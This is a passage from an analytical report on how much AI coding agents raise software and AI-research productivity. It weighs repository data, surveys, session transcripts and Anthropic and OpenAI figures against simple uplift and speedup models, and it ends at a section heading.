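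Visible traces also miss much AI use. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* (2026), agents leave many more traces in repositories than code completion did, but these traces come with important caveats. When Demirer and colleagues checked public traces against GitHub's internal data, they found that the traces identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent.

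Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found 9,428 pull requests that agents had visibly written in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025, about 4% of the closed pull requests they collected. The projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, but the rate ranged from 90% for OpenAI's Codex to 38% for Cognition's Devin.

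Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time each project had been using agents into four equal parts and found that merge rates stayed fairly stable. The agents could have improved without raising merge rates if developers gave better agents harder jobs. Most of the work was repetitive and well defined, the kind of work where success is easiest.

They also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. People had already rejected the worst of the agents' work, so this result applies to agents with human review and might not hold if the review became less careful.

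### Faster delivery, less stable software

DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations deliver software, covers far more companies but relies on what people report. Its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, sums up the result as higher throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". Throughput is how quickly and how often changes reach users, and instability is how often those changes fail and need repair.

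Earlier DORA research had linked AI use to slower delivery. TechTarget reports that this link had disappeared by 2025, but AI use was still linked to instability. Harvey expects throughput to improve first, because companies feel more pressure to go faster than to make releases more reliable.

These are correlations from a survey, and companies that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks with their releases. The result is still a useful check on the evidence from the company that doubled its pull requests, where reverts did not rise. DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, and a company with good tests and plenty of money for tools may avoid problems that are common elsewhere.

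In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the financial returns to AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes productivity falling over the first one to three months and then rising. If that pattern is common, short studies of new users will underestimate the eventual gain.

### Can teams move the bottleneck?

Amdahl's law is a weaker objection if AI can take over the later stages too. Suppose a team spends 30 of every 100 hours on coding, 30 on review and testing, and 40 on everything else. Removing the coding time makes the team 1.43 times as fast. Removing the review and testing time as well makes it 2.5 times as fast, and halving the remaining 40 hours brings it to five times its original speed.

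Each step has a larger proportional effect than the one before, even though the last saves only 20 hours. This matters for the feedback loop because research effort could respond more strongly to capability as AI moves into later stages.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, twice as much as code completion did, and raised pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages of development, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI improves. Interviewed for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggested that companies form smaller teams and move people to the late stages where work piles up.

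InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed the way it tests code, monitors it and undoes faulty changes as the volume of code grew.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated test runs from August 2026, using data from CircleCI, which sells the service that runs such tests. At the start of the year, AI-written code had been breaking builds and needing repeated repairs. By August, tests on the main shared code were passing more often and teams were fixing failures sooner, but most teams had started more work than they could finish and still weren't delivering any faster.

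Replacing human reviewers with AI removes the bottleneck only if the AI reviewers find the problems that people used to find. If they do, the company that doubled its pull requests has made a lasting gain. If they miss problems that take a year to surface, developers will lose part of that gain when they have to fix them. The records end in April 2026, which is too early to show which outcome is occurring.

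In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A company that was keen on AI and spent freely on it still took ten months to double one count, which fits that view. But a company whose agents can rewrite its testing and review systems might adapt faster than businesses did to earlier technologies.

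### Whether new models widen the gain

To see whether the gain grew as models improved, Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell from its early peak and held steady under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. People who adopted code completion in 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same, had no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, caused most of the increase.

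He and his colleagues found no such jump. After each of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, AI users at their company gained no more than non-users did, once the comparison allowed for how much AI each person had already used. But only 36 non-users were left to compare with after the last release, and the comparison can't detect a benefit that reached everyone at once.

The sharp rise after Opus 4.5 is the more direct evidence that better models help more, but it comes from a self-selected group of early enthusiasts and covers only a short time after the model's release. It is also a rise in commits, and gains in commits shrink more than gains in other output by the time software is released. A larger effect on commits would strengthen the feedback loop only if the later stages of development kept pace.

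Most of the firms and projects in these studies do not build AI, but two open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang, are more closely connected to its development. Both run trained language models efficiently on chips, so improvements to them make AI cheaper to use, including for AI research. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that merged pull requests rose from 38 a month in 2023 to an average of 797 in 2025 and early 2026 at vLLM, and from 42 a month in early 2024 to 743 at SGLang.

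Most of this growth came from more people contributing, though it looks like what a strong feedback loop would produce. Monthly contributors rose from 12 to 274 at vLLM and from 14 to 186 at SGLang. Merged pull requests per contributor fell from about 3.2 to 2.9 at vLLM and rose from about 3 to 4 at SGLang. The typical pull request stayed about the same size. There is no comparison group, and both projects would probably have attracted many contributors anyway as demand for AI grew.

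The study attributes less than 0.2% of merged pull requests to automated accounts and calls the growth "overwhelmingly human-driven". That conclusion goes too far, because the account name only shows who submitted the code, and people can submit agent-written code under their own names.

Reviewers again seem to have fallen behind. For every 100 pull requests that people opened, vLLM merged about 69 in the second half of 2024 and 54 in the later period, while SGLang's figure fell from 70 to 62. Even a perfect count of merged changes would not measure how much they improved the software. One could measure that by running the same model on the same chip with each successive version of vLLM and comparing how much text it produces per second.

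## Surveys and work transcripts

Company logs can show that someone merged more code, but not whether the work was more valuable to the team. Researchers usually have to ask people to find that out. They can also use transcripts of coding-agent sessions to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Both methods rely on someone guessing what would have happened without AI, and the developers in METR's early-2025 trial got that wrong by about 40 percentage points.

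### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders and managers (48). On average, respondents had 12 years of programming experience but only seven months with coding agents.

METR surveyed a convenience sample of people it could easily reach through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI or unusually good experiences with it. Surveying everyone at one organization reduces this problem. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study by Stray and colleagues at a Norwegian public agency, and *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports on a company-wide survey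 in which developers were very satisfied with tools like GitHub Copilot but reported fairly modest time savings.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives the wording of the value questions, which in short were:

- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
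- What fraction of the value you deliver now could you still produce without AI?

The median answers imply a value uplift of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and a speed uplift of 3. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

### A dashboard that nobody much needed

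Speed uplift can be much larger than value uplift when people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work without AI, and the other four having an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 156/40, or 3.9.

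But the team hardly needed the dashboard. If it was as useful as five hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the week produced the equivalent of 41 hours' work instead of 40, a value uplift of 1.025. The researcher could still truthfully report working almost four times as fast.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

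METR argues that value uplift normally falls between two other figures. The lower is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it, which in this example is 1, or no faster. The upper is the speed uplift of 3.9, which is calculated as if the dashboard were worth 120 hours of work.

This assumes that people know how much AI helps and choose the most valuable work. If the dashboard was worth only two hours of ordinary work, the value uplift would be 0.95, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the agent. That could easily happen because, as Kwa points out, people may spend more time on code just because writing it with AI is fun.

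METR expected a bigger gap between the speed and value answers than it found. People may have done fewer Cadillac tasks than METR thought. But METR also suspects that people often think about speed when asked about productivity. If some of them did so here, their value answers are too high as well.

### Checking the answers

METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they showed several signs of bad data, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%. Among the rest, people who gave a high answer to one of the three value questions tended to give high answers to the others, though the correlations were moderate. This consistency is weak evidence that the answers are right, because someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output may answer all three questions too high.

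The answers were also less consistent than they should have been. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should say that they could produce half as much value without it, but the question about fractions gave noticeably different answers from the one about months.

The question about copies should have produced the highest answers, because several people have to divide the work and coordinate. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a similar distinction between multiplying the number of staff and multiplying everyone's speed, and says the first is much less useful. It says a poll in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain is hard to interpret, partly for this reason. METR's respondents did not clearly give higher answers for copies, so they may not have noticed the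 difference.

METR's own staff, who knew about the 40-point error, reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have corrected for the error, or overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that most other respondents' answers were too high.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold uplift on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. Another seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than tenfold value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

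This group is too small and extreme to show how much the typical respondent exaggerated. But other research also suggests that people's impressions are more favorable than measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund found that studies of AI coding assistants reported more neutral and negative results when they used objective measures or statistical tests than when they relied on opinions. At the Norwegian agency, developers said they felt more productive, but two years of data from 703 repositories showed no statistically significant rise in activity. The developers could still have been right, since counts of commits and lines of code miss some improvements.

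METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a better idea of what an employee's work is worth. They would also be more likely to notice when one person's extra output creates work for someone else. The Financial Times similarly argues that a company's output depends on how its people work together, so individual gains can't simply be added up.

### Estimating time savings from transcripts

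In a separate study, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code. For each person and day, it calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR measured the time a person spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would have been active in two windows, or 20 minutes. METR did not count extra time for working with several agents at once.

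One language model then summarised the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results. The second model was instructed to exclude failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents. If it estimated two hours for the results from that morning, the factor would be 120/20, or 6.

The estimates ranged from about 2 to 12 for the seven people, or from about 1.5 to 13 allowing for day-to-day variation.

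| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Average number of main agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Staff member A often had more than ten sessions open and moved between projects while agents worked. This may be a real advantage that METR's early-2025 trial missed, because its developers did one task at a time. But running more agents also makes it easier to take on work of little value. In A's most extreme session, which had a factor of 196, A used two messages to have an agent compare 23 software tools. The model estimated that this would have taken 13 hours by hand, but few people would spend that long on it.

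METR calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the person became. One reason is that some of the work consists of "Cadillac tasks", which the person wouldn't have done without AI. In a small sample of one staff member's work, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If they had been worth nothing, a factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2.

Another reason is that the model probably overestimated how long the work would take by hand. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by staff, and the model's were usually longer, though typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also assessed each session separately, so it could count the same work twice if someone started again after a failure. When METR asked several staff how much time they had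 saved, all of them gave lower figures than the model's.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. A person who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The speedup measured from transcripts is therefore an upper bound on the overall speedup, but not a strict one, because the person might also use AI outside Claude Code, which could in principle save even more time. METR doubts that this was true of its staff.

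Counting ten-minute windows can also miss time spent checking the agent's work. If the person in the example was reading code between 9:10 and 9:30, the task took 40 minutes and the factor was 3 rather than 6. The method can overcount time too, because a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* has the same problem. It used Claude to estimate time savings across 100,000 conversations, but could not see how long people spent checking the answers afterwards. According to METR, Anthropic combined an 80% time saving with the roughly 11% of work, weighted by wages, that Claude was regularly used for, and got an overall productivity gain of about 17%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it does well. For example, Claude might translate a simple paragraph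 five times as fast as a person without making all of a translator's work five times as fast.

### When self-reports rise

The median value uplift in METR's survey rose by 54% in a year, from 1.3 to 2. That growth could be accurate even if both figures are too high. In the early-2025 trial, developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.49. The trial measured time rather than value, but if everyone in the survey overstated their uplift by that same factor in both years, the true figures would be about 0.87 and 1.34, still a 54% rise.

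The growth estimate would be wrong if the bias had changed. If growing enthusiasm had raised the bias factor from 1.49 to 1.8, the true uplift in 2026 would be 1.11, and the rise would be only 27%. At a factor of about 2.3, there would have been no rise.

Memory is another problem, because METR asked about both years in the same survey. People who now use much better agents may remember the tools of early 2025 as worse than they seemed at the time, which would exaggerate the growth. The recalled 1.3 is close to the 1.25 that developers in the trial believed at the time, which is somewhat reassuring, although the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

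People who recently started getting a lot out of AI may also have been more likely to respond. Their uplift would have risen faster than other people's, so the survey could overstate growth in uplift even if everyone remembered and reported their own accurately.

Changes in what people work on make a series of speed estimates over time even less reliable. Suppose a better agent next year lets the researcher from the earlier example build two such dashboards in four hours. The speed uplift would rise from 3.9 to 6.9, but if the second dashboard is worth only one hour of ordinary work, the value uplift would rise only from 1.025 to 1.05. Transcripts from successive years would have the same problem, even if the same model estimated all the times. Some developers in METR's second trial had already reported choosing different tasks now that they had agents.

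Even if the reported rise in value uplift is accurate, it would not show that the feedback loop was getting stronger, because the loop's strength depends on how much uplift responds to each gain in capability. If capability doubled in each year covered by the survey, the rise from 1.3 to 2 would imply an elasticity of about 0.62, and the expected rise from 2 to 2.5 an elasticity of about 0.32. Taken literally, these figures imply that respondents expected uplift to become less responsive to capability. But the second figure is based on a forecast, and most of the respondents' work probably doesn't go into building better AI.

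Surveying the same people over time would help with the problem of memory. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The engineers stayed positive about their own productivity, even as their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and mental effort. But they rated the change in their productivity on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", so someone whose gain grew from 50% to 200% might have given the same answer both times. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey at Anthropic because its answer options were too coarse.

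METR wants to survey its respondents again. If people who reported an uplift of 2 in 2026 later remember it as 1.5, that would be direct evidence that memory exaggerates growth. METR could also compare respondents' forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year, although both could be biased in the same direction.

To find out whether the bias is changing, researchers need to compare self-reports with measured gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that could provide those measurements. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This comparison didn't require participants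 to imagine working without AI. If METR repeated the pilot with each new model and asked participants how much the model had helped, it could see whether their estimates were drifting further from the measured gains.

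## What AI companies report about their own development

A feedback loop would start inside the companies that train the leading models, but most productivity studies take place elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures about their own work. They choose what to release, and Anthropic published its latest figures around the time it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

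### Anthropic's code counts

Anthropic's longest data series is the amount of code each engineer adds to the company's shared codebase per day. Anthropic reports that this amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer.

| Period | Code per person per day (2024 = 1) |
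|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | About 1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 |

The figures for the two quarters before the eightfold one come from a July 2026 note by Kwa. The last figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

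*When AI builds itself* gives two baselines for Anthropic's eightfold figure. The introduction compares 2026 with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. The figure can't be exactly right for both, because output was already rising in 2025. If engineers in 2025 averaged 1.75 times the earlier level, for example, the five-year average would be 1.15 times that level, and eight times that average would be 9.2 times the 2024 level. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which is equivalent to 2024 because output was flat over those years.

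The eightfold figure is also an average, although Anthropic attributes it to "the typical engineer". According to Kwa, it is all the code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. A few people running many agents could therefore account for much of the increase. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

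The share of code written by Claude has risen too, from over 80% of merged code in May to over 90% of code contributions in September, though the two figures may not count the same code. Anthropic's leaders were already giving figures of 90% or more before May, but those included scripts and experimental code that never reached the main codebase. The 80% figure is conservative, since Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from other automatic tools.

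If AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers aren't necessarily ten times as productive. The company could reach 90% without producing any more code than before, if its engineers had Claude write what they used to type. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Such figures can also be vague. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI was writing 80% of the company's code, he added that it was hard to know what percentage AI wasn't writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that he might have meant 80% of the lines, or that AI played some part in 80% of the coding, which could be true even if programmers accepted only one suggestion per file.

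### What Anthropic's staff and tests add

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the dashboards and other extras that inflate estimates of speed. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

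Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

Anthropic tests every new model on the same task, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But newer models have become much better at one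 task that matters for whether AI can speed up its own development.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out badly. Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which had access to how the session ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

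With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The test also favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Models that often improve on poor decisions may still make research worse if they replace people who usually decide well.

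Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which matters because an improvement that works only in small experiments would not strengthen the loop.

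### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI stated in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share must have been 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%, but the growth figure alone doesn't show how much compute the agents now use. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would be a small change in how OpenAI does research, leaving nearly all the compute free for experiments. Growth from 0.5% to 50% would be a major change, because agents would take up half the compute.

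Staff now use agents much more. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as much text with its AI products in June 2026 as in November 2025. That text includes failed attempts, and agents can produce a lot of text without speeding up research.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that the overall pace of research probably would not rise as fast as these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

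*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some results from a November report, which show that agents' performance was still uneven. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. If these tasks are a fair sample of the work, agents can watch a training run overnight in place of a researcher, but people still have to do much of the difficult engineering.

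The agents can also be expensive. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing power a day on them, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days.

### Anthropic's R&D automation index

Counts of code and text don't show which parts of AI development the models have taken over. To measure this, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D automation index in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

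1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how people at Anthropic do each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
4. A separate Claude model used those findings to give the work an automation level.

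Epoch AI proposed the levels, which run from AL0 to AL5 and resemble those for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI is not used. At the middle levels, AI assists or collaborates with a person. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without any human involvement.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

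The index rose from under 1% to 26%, but it can exaggerate a change because it counts only work that crosses a threshold. If AI did 45% of each of 100 tasks in February and 55% in August, and a rater said that AI led whenever it did more than half, the index would jump from 0 to 100%, although AI had taken over only another tenth of the work. The index could also miss large gains in work that stayed just below the threshold.

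Claude also rates its own contribution, and it might overrate work that looks complete but needed a lot of correction. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It would also need to use the same rating model for every measurement, because switching to one that gives higher ratings would look like an increase in automation.

Even an accurate index would not measure how much AI speeds up R&D. If AI leads a quarter of the work but a person spends most of the saved time supervising it, research may barely speed up. If the 26% took no human time and the rest of the work took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. The index is more useful for showing whether AI has moved from coding into choosing experiments and interpreting results, where a shortage of human time could otherwise stop the loop.

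### The measures that are still missing

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues argue that companies should measure the effects of automation as well as its extent. They worry that existing evidence, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect real research or show whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work. For example, they say, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner without defences also arriving sooner.

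Alongside its index of the extent of AI R&D automation, Anthropic published how it divides its computing power between AI R&D and safety research, which bears on the balance between capabilities and safety. This split should be interpreted carefully because safety research generally uses less computing power than training frontier models does. A company could assign a third of its staff to safety and still give that work a small share of its computing power.

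The measures of staff time, spending and algorithmic efficiency that Chan and colleagues propose would also help show whether the automation has sped up progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the follow-up to its September report, comes closer to providing them. It covers code, experiments, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, how researchers spend their time, and how agent use compares with the cost of human labour. If both companies reported all of these every quarter, using fixed definitions, outsiders could check whether automation rose before algorithmic progress sped up, and whether this happened at both companies.

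### What eight times the code implies for research

The researcher uplift of 2.83 that Kwa gets from eight times the code comes from a simple model, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps only with coding:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, here 8, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes is half.

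One might expect the answer to depend heavily on how well extra code can replace other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting them. Kwa tests this with a more general model, in which σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If coding becomes g times as fast, then:

uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

The formulas don't work at exactly σ = 1, where the simpler model applies. For any other σ, the second formula gives the coding speed needed to explain eight times the code, and the first gives the resulting uplift.

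| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers have little use for extra code, so they spend less time coding. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding became extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller gain in speed produces the same increase. The greater usefulness of the code then roughly offsets the smaller gain in speed.

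This cancellation works best when output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.39. Kwa's estimate is robust because 8 is close to that number, and it would not be robust if the increase were much larger or smaller.

If coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions, and coding originally took half of all time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in useful code at Anthropic would therefore rule out fixed proportions. But much of the extra code may have little use, so the reported increase doesn't prove that Anthropic has escaped the bottlenecks seen at other software companies.

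The share of time spent coding affects the estimated uplift much more than σ does. Kwa used half because that was about the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. The simple model gives an uplift of 1.87 if the true share was 30% and 4.29 if it was 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had coding agents.

### Why uneven gains lower the estimate

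AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a script to plot results, more than writing high-stakes code, where a mistake could ruin a large training run. Counting lines gives both kinds equal weight. Kwa therefore separates the two and assumes the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. He also assumes neither kind is a good substitute for the other.

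If low-stakes code took up 70% of coding time before AI, then in the model, writing low-stakes code must become 13.8 times as fast and writing high-stakes code 2.4 times as fast. Researchers then produce about 9.7 times as much low-stakes code and about 4.1 times as much high-stakes code. They write eight times as many lines overall, but their code is worth only about 5.7 times as much as before. The square root of 5.7 gives an uplift of 2.39.

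Kwa estimates uplifts between 2.33 and 2.66 when low-stakes code initially takes up anywhere from 90% to 30% of coding time. Uneven gains therefore reduce the estimate, but not below 2.

### Three ways the code could be worth less

AI-written code can also be wordier. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, according to a central estimate that Kwa calls "sketchy". If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the true increase is 4.4 times instead of eight, and the model with uneven gains gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

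Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. When output reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, AI was already writing most of the code, so the later rise to eight times doesn't come mainly from replacing human code with wordier AI code. He also doesn't find the newer models much wordier than the ones they replaced. But this might change as researchers stop reading the code, since they have little reason to ask for shorter files if only agents will open them.

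A second problem is that some of the code is for "Cadillac tasks", like the dashboard that nobody needed much. In Kwa's model, extra code becomes less and less useful, which allows for some of this, but there may be more such code than the model predicts.

The third is time that researchers spend coding just because it has become fun, which raises the code count but harms the research. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI helps more, whereas wordy code might multiply the count by a roughly constant factor.

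Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could easily invalidate the argument. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that very low-value code inflates the count by another factor of two. Adjusting for both leaves about 2.7 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of 1.63 in the simple model. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but would not revise an estimate that far based on a single measure.

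But AI surely helps with some work other than coding. If it makes the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. After considering all of this, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for coding agents alone. That seems a reasonable rough guess, but the public data fit anything from well under 2 to over 3.

### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

Kwa converts researcher uplift into R&D speedup with a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

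R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Holding computing power constant isolates AI's contribution and makes the second term 1. The simple model's 2.83 then gives 1.77, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives 1.66, and Rush's less favourable case gives 1.31.

The exponents are rough estimates, and Anthropic has suggested a much weaker effect. It said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift is the fourfold gain staff reported, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research is very sceptical of this and guesses that a fivefold uplift would be enough. Redwood's figure is higher than the 3.5-fold uplift implied by Kwa's formula, but it refers to overall AI progress, which also depends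 on how fast training compute grows.

The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming that each relationship follows a constant power.

| Researcher uplift | Speedup if doubling takes 3.5 times (Kwa) | If it takes 5 times (Redwood Research) | If it takes 40 times (Anthropic's statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 (wordier code, low estimate) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
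| 2.83 (simple model) | 1.77 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 4 (staff poll) | 2.14 | 1.82 | 1.30 |

Anthropic's statement would mean that even a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only 30%. That could be true if computing power were such a tight bottleneck that 40 times as much research labour, with the same chips, would only double the pace. But such a small gain seems implausible, because so many extra hours of planning and analysis would probably get more out of each experiment.

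Kwa also warns against being too reassured by a speedup below 2. Computing power at AI companies is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year under the same formula. If the company had eight times as many chips and its researchers reached an uplift of 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two.

### Anthropic's judgement that the pace had not doubled

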